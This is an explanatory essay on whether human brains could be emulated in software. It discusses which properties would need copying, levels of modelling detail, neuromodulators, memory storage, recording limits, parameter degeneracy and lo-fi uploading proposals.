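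*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at how the system works instead. An assessor works out what a neuroscientific theory of consciousness implies about AI and derives "indicators", features that would count as evidence of consciousness if the theory were right. The assessor then checks whether a particular system has them. The result is a degree of confidence that the system is conscious, based on which indicators it has and how plausible the theories behind them are.

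Butlin, Long and 17 co-authors first presented the method in a 2023 report, which Simon and Long (2023) summarise in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. That version assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, and took its indicators from six theories, according to Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell*. One was global workspace theory, in which many specialised systems work in parallel and share information through a single system. An assessor would look for a similar arrangement in an AI. In the latest version, Butlin and colleagues allow indicators from any existing or future neuroscientific theory, and treat functionalist theories as an important group.

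Some invented numbers show why copying might do better on this approach. Suppose an assessor is 40% confident that consciousness requires a global workspace and nothing else, 30% that it requires some different functional arrangement, and 30% that it requires specific biological properties that no computer has. A designer has built an AI with a workspace but without the other arrangement. Engineers have made an emulation that reproduces the whole functional organisation of a human brain.

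| What consciousness depends on | Assessor's confidence | Would the designed AI be conscious? | Would the emulation be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global workspace | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Another functional arrangement | 30% | No | Yes |
| Specific biological properties | 30% | No | No |
| Overall chance of consciousness | | 40% | 70% |

Emulation has an advantage over design because it copies the brain of a conscious person. If consciousness depends on a functional arrangement, that brain must have had it, and an emulation that reproduces the brain's whole functional organisation must have it too. The engineers don't need to know which arrangement it is, whereas a designer must either know or build in every plausible candidate.

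The copy benefits, however, only if it keeps whatever made the original conscious. A plaster cast of a magnet has the same shape but won't pick up a pin. If consciousness depends on the brain's biology, an emulation on ordinary computer chips might be no more conscious than a designed AI. Someone 90% confident of this dependence would give even a perfect functional copy only a 10% chance of being conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that no one, including experts, knows whether advanced AI systems will soon be conscious, and devotes a chapter to whether a biological substrate matters.

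The reply also applies if functionalism is true. Engineers would have to leave out some of the brain's detail to make the model small enough to run, and that detail might include the arrangement that consciousness depends on. The copy could then behave much like the original person and still lack what made that person conscious.

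## Which properties of a brain would have to be copied?

No software copy of a brain could have every property of the original. It wouldn't weigh 1.4 kilograms or need a blood supply, but these differences wouldn't make it a worse copy. An emulation needs only what Sandberg and Bostrom call the "relevant properties" of the brain, but somebody has to decide which properties those are. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum, a philosopher sceptical about emulation, asks whether a wiring diagram would be enough or whether the brain's chemistry and other fine details matter too.

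### Relevant to what?

Which properties have to be copied depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a program can emulate the result of a calculation without repeating every step the original computer took, but may need a detailed model of the electronics to emulate an analogue video effect.

Which properties of a brain would have to be copied depends on what the copy has to do. New neurons grow in a few regions of the adult brain, over a week or more. A copy that had to run faithfully for only a few days could probably leave this out, but one that had to form long-term memories normally might not be able to. A copy without the spinal cord would lose some learned control of the body and might need months of rehabilitation. That would make it less useful, but people with spinal injuries don't become different people. A copy whose synapses never changed would probably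 be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

The roadmap arranges the possible purposes in a hierarchy of success criteria.

| Criterion | What the project achieves | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale | Their structure, chemistry and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain | Enough information to infer function from structure |
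| 2. Brain database | A link between the parts list and the scan | A one-to-one match between scan and model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep | The general causal behaviour of the small parts |
| 4. Species generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Long-term change, responses and learning capacity |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's | That brain's responses and most of its memories and skills |
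| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job | Depends on the role |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Experiences of the kind the original brain would have had | True consciousness, like a normal human being's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | Whatever would make it rational for the original to care about the copy's future as its own |

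Sandberg and Bostrom leave criteria 6a to 6c unexamined, citing the "complexities and conceptual issues of consciousness". They add that it isn't obvious whether an emulation that met criteria 4 and 5 would also meet 6a to 6c.

The entry for mind emulation (criterion 6b) shows why they stopped there. The last column gives engineers something to measure for criterion 3, but for 6b it requires only that the emulation be conscious, which restates the goal without naming a property to copy.

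The objection is therefore much weaker for behaviour than for consciousness. A team that wants to preserve behaviour can leave a detail out of a model and check whether the model still does what the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question", and for behaviour that is nearly right. The team still has to decide what counts as failure, for instance whether a copy can be slightly more irritable than the original. But it doesn't need a definition of intelligence to do this, any more than it would to test a designed AI.

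Behavioral tests can't establish whether a copy is conscious, since it could lack consciousness and still behave like the original. Mandelbaum argues that even if the mind is entirely physical, the level of detail an emulation needs depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role. This seems plausible for beliefs, but it is much less clear for the experience of seeing green.

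### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale of how detailed a model is. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated the computing demands of emulating a human brain at most of its levels. From level 5 to level 9, each level includes the details of the one before.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
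|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and the states of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
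| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Every individual molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

At level 6, for example, the model divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. If each update takes 1,000 calculations and the model updates every quantity 10,000 times a second, the computer has to perform 10²⁵ calculations per second.

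Sandberg and Bostrom describe these figures as rough and debatable. On their more optimistic assumptions about progress in computing, a million dollars would buy enough processing power for level 4 in 2019, level 5 in 2033, level 6 in 2044 and level 10 in 2111.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6 on this scale, a wide range, since level 6 demands ten million times as much processing power as level 4. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that a model needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical messengers contribute. The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general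 thought.

Since then, computers have improved more than knowledge of which level of detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which a single graphics processor can perform. They estimate that it would also need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds. But they still list which biological details are necessary as one of the field's main unresolved problems. Details that may be necessary include direct electrical connections between neurons, particular proteins, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

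### Lasers and turbulence

Copying the brain at any level above the finest will work only if the details below that level don't matter much. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an electromagnetic field, making patterns of light called modes grow or fade. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without representing the atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They contrast it with turbulence in a fluid, where small and large movements affect one another so strongly that nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones.

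Suppose that a brain's full state consists of a coarse part c, which a model keeps, and finer details d, which it leaves out. With scale separation, the coarse part follows a rule of its own, where I is the input:

c(t+1) = F(I, c(t))

This holds whatever the details are, apart from differences too small to matter. Without scale separation, the rule has to include the details:

c(t+1) = F(I, c(t), d(t))

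Two brains could then have the same c and receive the same input, yet go into different states. A model that recorded only c would predict the same next state for both, and so be wrong about at least one. More computing power wouldn't help, because the model would lack the information needed to distinguish them.

Emulation depends on there being a cut-off, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, below which the details need not be copied. Sandberg and Bostrom think one might lie at the synapse, where a simple description of how signals and connection strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. Another might lie between individual molecules and their concentrations. They admit that without a cut-off, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

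Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that small events in a brain can have large effects. This is a reason to doubt models that average over groups of neurons. But the stimulation changed what a whole cell did, so it doesn't show that scale separation fails below the neuron.

A cut-off for which properties to copy might work for one purpose and fail for another. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people in AI and philosophy ask much the same question when they ask what level of organisation intelligent, personal or conscious behaviour requires. Experience might require a different level from speech and action.

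### Same wiring, different function

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond to signals. They are the clearest reason a wiring diagram alone isn't enough.

In a hypothetical circuit, neurons A and B each send a signal of weight 1 to neuron C, which fires if the total reaches its threshold. The threshold starts at 2, but a chemical can lower it to 1.

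| A | B | Total signal | C with a threshold of 2 | C with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| Fires | Silent | 1 | Silent | Fires |
| Silent | Fires | 1 | Silent | Fires |
| Fires | Fires | 2 | Fires | Fires |

Without the chemical, C fires only if both A and B fire, but with it, either is enough. If A responded to the sight of food, B to its smell, and C made the animal eat, the chemical would make an animal that eats only food it can both see and smell start eating food it can only see or only smell, without changing a single connection.

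A modeller who knew about the chemical could repair the model by adding the threshold as another variable. The example therefore doesn't rule out emulation, but someone has to find out that the chemical exists, which neurons it affects and how strongly.

Neuromodulators can change how a real neural circuit behaves without changing its wiring. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, discuss a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in it. They can silence a connection that is present in the wiring, or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Some of the neurons switch between a fast rhythm and a slow one.

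In *C. elegans*, the chemical synapses of one sensory neuron make the worm avoid a certain pheromone, while the same neuron's electrical synapses encourage it to gather with other worms. The worm can switch between these behaviours in different circumstances, so a researcher can't predict which will occur from the wiring diagram alone. In the vertebrate eye, dopamine released around dawn helps switch the retina from night vision to day vision, partly by closing electrical connections on the pathway from the cells that detect dim light.

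Bargmann and Marder point out that modulators can spread well beyond the synapse or arrive through the bloodstream, so an electron microscope can't show which neurons they act on. But researchers can look for these neurons in other ways. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry messages outside synapses. The map combines the worm's anatomy with data on which genes each cell uses and which molecules bind to which receptors, and it shows a dense, decentralised network.

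Researchers can also learn a good deal from wiring. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes how a map of the fruit fly's nerve cord suggested that a group of eight neurons should influence the fly's escape circuit, which no earlier functional work had predicted. Experimenters then activated the neurons and found that they made the circuit's main cells more excitable. However, the researchers had to stain the tissue to establish which neurotransmitter the eight neurons used.

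Most current models still leave this chemistry out, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics* describes a recent model of the cortex that has no neuropeptides and keeps the brain's excitability constant, although its makers acknowledge that neuromodulators change it. This is like fixing C's threshold permanently. Such a simplification may be harmless only over short periods. According to *The use of Drosophila to study sleep impairments in stimulant use disorder*, models built from the fly's wiring can help predict the immediate effects of a change in activity, but are less suited to dopamine's slower effects on synapses and genes.

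In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and thought it very likely that an emulation would also need some that nobody had yet discovered. They considered this a minor problem for implementation, since the new chemicals would probably resemble the known ones. That may be true of the software, but finding out what each chemical does to each type of neuron is a much larger job, which they call "a sizeable challenge".

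### What neuroscientists think about memory

Memory is a useful test case because the purpose of copying it is fairly clear. An emulation without the original's memories would be a poor copy of that person, whatever else it got right. Some properties are easy to rule out as the basis of long-term memory. Patients can recall old memories after deep cooling has temporarily stopped their brain activity, so these memories can't depend on continuous activity.

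It is harder to say which structures do store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a group of experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational and systems neuroscience conference.

In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Respondents disagreed about how finely someone would have to examine a brain to read a memory from it. Most thought this would require seeing structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the atomic make-up of molecules. There was no clear consensus on what was needed between these limits, although a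 majority thought it would include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

These answers seem to conflict, but they are compatible if molecules matter mainly because they determine how strong a synapse is. Even then, a map of connections without the molecules would be missing something important. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory with genetics, where biologists know that groups of three DNA letters specify the parts of a protein. Neuroscientists don't agree on what, if anything, plays a similar role in memory.

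Many synapses sit on tiny outgrowths called dendritic spines, which disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms up. This suggests that information about their locations is stored elsewhere in the cell. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, conclude that most studies support a role for synapses in storing memories but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

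Survey respondents also estimated the probability that a brain preserved under ideal conditions could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had recordings from the same animal. The median estimate that anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have held a view close to the median. The median respondent gave even odds of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

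Only 12.1% of the engram experts and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those who started didn't finish. People who find the subject interesting may have been more likely to answer, although the invitation didn't mention emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of 21 people who work on preserving bodies for possible future revival agreed with the same statement about connections. That proportion is slightly higher, but the group is tiny and has more reason than most to hope the statement is true.

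### Copying more finely than necessary

If nobody knows which details matter, engineers could copy far more than they think they need. A photocopier similarly reproduces coffee stains along with the text, so its user never has to say which marks are letters.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. With a very detailed model as a "gold standard", researchers could simplify one part at a time and watch for changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend something similar for worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, in which researchers can collect data on structure, activity and molecules from the same animals. If this worked, researchers would discover the relevant properties along the way instead of having to specify them at the start.

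However, the computing power required rises very quickly with the level of detail. A computer just fast enough to run a level 6 model of a human brain in real time would take about 30 billion years to simulate one second at level 10. A model only one or two levels more detailed than necessary might be safe, but engineers couldn't identify it without already having a fair idea of which level was necessary.

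Finer copying also depends on knowing what to look for. Some synapses are "silent" because their membranes lack a certain type of receptor, and they can become active after stimulation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that silent and active synapses look the same in electron micrographs. A team could therefore take sharper pictures without learning which were which. It would have to know that the receptor mattered and have a method to detect it. Engineers would then have to understand how every part behaves at the finer level, which is partly why models built from the bottom up don't automatically work.

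Engineers also can't decide how much of the body to copy just by adding detail. They could model every molecule inside the skull and still leave out hormones from the rest of the body, or changes in the spinal cord from learning to walk.

### Copying "whatever this brain has"

A supporter of brain emulation might answer that nobody needs to describe the relevant properties, because engineers could point at a brain and say, "Copy whatever that has." Philosophers of language have studied a similar way of defining a word, by pointing to an example.

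Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they learned the chemistry. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam describes someone who points at a glass of liquid and says it is called water. The speaker presupposes that the liquid bears "a certain sameness relation" to other samples, but needn't know what makes them the same. People could therefore use "water" to refer to H₂O long before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

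Saul Kripke held a similar view. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Kripke's suggestion that the original concept of a cat is simply "that kind of thing". If cats turned out to be demons, we would say that cats weren't animals, rather than that there were no cats. On this type of account, people can refer to Einstein even if they have mistaken beliefs about him (*Historical causal theories*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By analogy, people who are badly wrong about minds might still be able to say which one they wanted to copy.

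Defining a kind by pointing at a sample runs into a well-known difficulty called the "qua problem" ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny give the example of someone who names a kind of animal by pointing at an echidna. The animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so something has to explain why the new word applies to echidnas and not to all mammals. A brain also belongs to many kinds. It is a network of cells that exchange spikes, a chemical system, and a living organ that burns glucose. The instruction to copy "that kind of thing" doesn't specify which of these the copy has to be.

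One solution is to add a description, such as "that kind of animal". For engineers, the equivalent would be something like "copy this brain as a processor of signals". That instruction is clear, but it specifies which properties matter, which the supporter of emulation hoped to avoid doing.

Reinikainen defends a solution that doesn't rely on descriptions, at least for familiar kinds such as cats and water. The word attaches to the "super-explanatory" property, the one that explains why the kind's other properties occur together. A cat's genes and ancestry, together with the environment it grows up in, explain why it has whiskers and hunts, whereas its whiskers don't explain why it is a cat. An engineer could similarly try to copy whatever explains the rest of what a brain does.

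This is the better version of the reply, and it may be good enough for behaviour. It gives researchers a target to look for without first defining intelligence. They still have to find it, though, just as people could name water before they knew how to make it. There may also be no single property to find, because what explains a person's speech might not explain their experiences. Engineers who had found only the first could build the mental equivalent of XYZ, something that talks like the person but lacks their experiences.

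The analogy is imperfect, and one difference favours copying. A copy can belong to several kinds at once, while a word for a kind has to pick out just one. A copy of an echidna would be both an echidna and a mammal. Similarly, a level 6 model of a brain keeps the features represented at levels 4 and 5, so engineers wouldn't have to choose between them. But even a more detailed program wouldn't metabolise glucose as a brain does, and on some theories of consciousness the physical material matters.

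Engineers could avoid deciding which properties to copy by building a second brain atom for atom, because the duplicate would have whatever the first brain had. Sandberg and Bostrom think that such a duplicate would appear to meet all their criteria, except possibly the one about personal identity. But it would be a biological brain, and whole brain emulation aims to run a brain as software.

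## Can a brain be copied without working out how it works?

A team that had decided which properties to copy would still have to measure them, build the model and fix it when it malfunctioned. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, doubts that anyone could do this without reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what its circuits are for and how they work. For example, some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals between neurons. A reverse-engineer like Byrnes wants to know how those receptors help the mouse survive.

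Someone copying a brain the way Hanson recommends would need to know only how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, not how the brain as a whole works. Byrnes agrees with his opponents that the first step is to map the connections of a human brain, but they disagree about whether a team could turn that map into a working model without learning what the circuits do.

Byrnes would like his opponents to be right that a brain can be copied without understanding how it works. Engineers who copied a kind and clever person this way couldn't easily alter the copy to make something more powerful and more dangerous. But his 2023 essay gives eight examples from neuroscience that make him pessimistic that such copying is possible.

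### Milk, nausea and backwards neurons

When a baby mammal suckles, oxytocin neurons in its mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers needed decades to reproduce it in a model built from individual neurons. In the textbook account of a neuron, dendrites are branches that receive signals. In the successful model, from 2008, they also release oxytocin and other chemicals, which spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Byrnes points out that these neurons are unusually easy to study, and that the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce.

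This is good evidence that it is hard to find out how a neuron turns inputs into outputs. It is weaker evidence that a modeller has to know what the neuron is for, because a recording of the bursts would have provided the same target to someone who didn't know they had anything to do with milk. But the bursts would only appear in a recording from a nursing animal, so knowing what a circuit is for helps experimenters decide when to record it.

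Byrnes's next example is that an animal learns to avoid a taste if it feels sick a few hours after eating, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a mechanism in the insular cortex that seems to explain the delay. A new taste starts two molecular processes inside the neurons. Both begin within 15 to 30 minutes, and one ends after about three hours, the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds might give it the same input on two days and get different results because of something the animal had eaten five hours earlier.

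As with neuromodulators, a modeller could add these molecules to the model, but would have to know about them to make sense of the data.

Most synapses join two neurons, but some in the thalamus, a region that passes information from the senses to the cortex, join three, and one of the three sends signals out through a dendrite. Byrnes suspects that the brain contains many more oddities like this.

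Neurons can also store information in the cell nucleus, by changing which genes are active. Byrnes accepts the usual view that human learning depends mainly on changes in and around synapses, but he doesn't think storage in the nucleus is rare enough to ignore. He isn't sure that anyone could measure gene activity in slices of human brain. If a team left gene activity out of their model and the model failed, they wouldn't know whether the omission was the reason. If they knew what the gene activity did for a particular circuit, they could work out what the model was missing, and perhaps find a simpler substitute.

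### Counting parts and circuits

Byrnes uses these examples to question the assumption that studying the brain's components would take far less work than studying its circuits. That would be true if the brain had 50 kinds of component, such as types of neuron, and 5,000 kinds of functional circuit, but Byrnes thinks the two numbers may be about equal. Many receptors, for example, set off chains of reactions inside a neuron that can change almost anything about it, over almost any period, and someone would have to trace those reactions in every type of neuron that has them. He also thinks there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuit, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to build the rest of the body too.

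The argument about genes helps Byrnes less than it seems to, because genes also have to specify the components, so if they limit the number of circuits, they also limit the number of odd synapses. Nor do the numbers of components and circuits reliably indicate how much work it would take to understand them. A laboratory might study a thousand types of neuron with one automated procedure but need a new idea for each circuit. Byrnes weakens the assumption that components are few and circuits many, but he doesn't show that reverse-engineering would be less work.

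The Blue Brain Project gives some idea of how many components there are. Henry Markram started it in Lausanne in 2005 to build detailed models of rodent brains from measurements of their parts. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons in about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, and sorted the neurons into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. The researchers had measured only a small fraction of the connections, so they inferred the rest using rules based on factors such as how close the neurons' branches came to one another.

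The model reproduced a range of laboratory results. But in 2009 Markram had said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years, and the project closed at the end of 2024 without emulating even a whole mouse brain. Byrnes could reasonably cite this as an example of how hard it is to build upwards from parts. But the team never had a complete wiring diagram to copy, so the project wasn't a fair test of copying.

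### Finding out why a model is wrong

Byrnes has a better argument, which is about debugging. If a model built from parts behaves wrongly, the fault could be a missing chemical, a misplaced connection, a badly estimated synapse, or a type of neuron that behaves differently in a living brain. A modeller who knows that a circuit is supposed to keep a sound in memory for ten seconds can look for whatever is making the memory fade, but without that knowledge can see only that something is wrong. Even when a model seems to work, it is hard to tell whether a part is accurate enough without knowing what that part is supposed to do.

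Supporters of copying can answer that researchers could check the model against the original brain. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second in the animal but only 5 times a second in the model. The researchers could give the model neuron exactly the inputs that the real one received. If it then fired 20 times a second, the fault would be in the model neurons that send it signals. If it still fired 5 times, the fault would be in the model of that neuron. The researchers could check the whole model this way without knowing what any of the neurons were for.

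In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) describe a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex. They built it from measurements of the wiring, the synapses and the electrical behaviour of different cell types, then trained it to match recordings of brain activity in mice watching moving stripes. The trained model also did well with new levels of contrast and with natural scenes. The team didn't need a theory of how the visual cortex makes sense of a picture, because they trained the model to match recorded activity.

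But they did know it was the visual cortex, so they knew to show the mice pictures. For much of the brain, nobody knows what the equivalent of a picture would be. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, makes a similar point in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Fiete sees some promise in early models that combine a wiring diagram with knowledge of what a circuit does, but thinks the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where researchers don't know what most of the circuits do.

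### What researchers can record

Checking a model neuron by neuron would require recordings of nearly every neuron in the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Approximate number of neurons | Largest share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 50% |
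| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples, from patients |

Even these figures overstate what the recordings capture. Most of the large recordings come from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when calcium enters them as they fire. It typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to show every spike. The recordings last minutes or hours, and experimenters often have to hold the animal's head still. Researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds.

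Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, thinks the main obstacle to emulation is getting enough data to set the model's parameters. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he calculates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The best current methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, so they would need to produce 700 times as many measurements for a mouse brain and 860,000 times as many for a human brain.

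Computing power is a smaller problem. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, at 1/120 of normal speed. But the researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation didn't copy the connections of any particular brain.

Wiring diagrams are improving much faster than recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that having people check a map of the mouse brain for errors would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Software has since taken over much of this checking, and Schons now thinks a team could make the whole map in about five years for $100 million. Dead tissue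 has the advantage of keeping still, so a team can take as long as it likes to photograph it.

Researchers may therefore have a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain long before they can record most of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Holler and colleagues made some progress with mammals in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But a rule that works in a fish might not work in a person, and this would be hard to check without recordings from the person.

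Experts also disagree about what a model has to match. ZAPBench, a test based on young zebrafish, gives a model ten seconds of recorded brain activity and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds across more than 70,000 neurons. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's, whatever happens inside it. There is a similar dispute about how closely an emulation's simulated body must match the original.

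### Different settings, same behaviour

Even a complete recording of a brain might not show how its neurons work. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on its ion channels, tiny pores in its membrane. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* explains that different combinations of channels can produce much the same spikes, which neuroscientists call degeneracy, so recordings of spikes rarely reveal which combination a neuron has.

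A simple example shows why it matters. Suppose a signal of strength 1 reaches a neuron through a connection, which multiplies it by a weight. The neuron then multiplies the result by its own "gain" to produce its output. Two models have different settings:

| | Weight | Gain | Normal output | Output after a drug raises the gain by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

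If the real neuron's output is 6, both models fit, and ordinary recording can't show which is right. An experimenter could find out by giving the drug. Or, if a wiring diagram showed that the weight was 3, the gain would have to be 2.

Interventions like the drug are useful for this reason. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers need far less data to work out a neuron's rule if they stimulate some neurons and record others than if they only watch. One method, optogenetics, uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed using experiments of this kind to find out how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. That would be a very pure form of Hanson's approach. It would take thousands of hours of experiments, even for an animal with only 300 neurons.

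Experimenters couldn't avoid the problem by studying each cell on its own. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. Whole circuits can also behave alike despite internal differences. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares 47 model networks of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences distinct. All 47 performed this function, but with very different synaptic strengths, and in one of them an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired. Someone who tested only whether the networks performed the function would have accepted that one too.

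In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar investigated how far a connectome removes this ambiguity. They used artificial "teacher" networks in place of brains. For each teacher, they gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the settings of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fruit fly circuits, one that controls a larva's movements and one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

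With the wiring, the student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance after training on only a few recorded ones, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on how many neurons the network had. For instance, if the activity of a thousand neurons changed with the direction the fly was facing, recording a few of them might be enough to predict the rest. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record.

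This is probably the most encouraging result for people who want to copy large brains, since wiring diagrams are improving faster than the rest of the data. But predictions can be well above chance and still fall far short of an emulation, and nobody knows the dimensionality of everything a human brain does. The teacher and student were also both artificial networks, so the student only had to find the right settings. A model of a real brain may lack a setting, such as one for a molecule that stays active for eight hours. Most of Byrnes's examples are things modellers might leave out in this way, and better estimates of the existing settings wouldn't make up for the missing ones.

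### Lo-fi uploading

In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Randal Koene warns of a "combinatorial explosion" in estimating parameters. If a model had 20 unknown parameters with 10 possible values each, a team that could check only the model's overall behaviour would have 10²⁰ combinations to try. If the team could check each parameter separately, it would need only 200 tests.

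Training doesn't require trying every combination of settings, because the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each one to reduce the error. *Jaxley* describes a simulator that can do this for biologically detailed models. In one experiment, it adjusted about 106,000 settings in a network containing 64 realistic model cells from the hippocampus until the network could recognise handwritten digits. No hippocampus evolved to do that with 64 cells, so the experiment shows that a detailed model can learn a task without its settings matching those of any brain.

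Some researchers would go further and leave out most of the biology. At the same workshop, a group proposed "lo-fi" (low-fidelity) uploading of a mouse. According to Foresight Institute (2023), they would record video and audio of the mouse's whole life, then use the recordings to derive an artificial neural network that could control a virtual twin. They would also scan the mouse's connectome, perhaps at high resolution only in selected places. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut suggests combining data on behaviour with recordings of neurons, and says this might be achieved sooner than recording every neuron in an animal. *WBE and DRL* describes a related idea, in which an AI system learns to imitate human brain activity from sources such as brain scans and eye movements.

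Lo-fi uploading would spare engineers many of the problems that worry Byrnes. They wouldn't have to find out how oxytocin neurons synchronise, because they could train the network to produce a pulse every few minutes. If a chemical affected what the mouse did, its effects would be in the recordings, and the network could learn them without anyone identifying the chemical.

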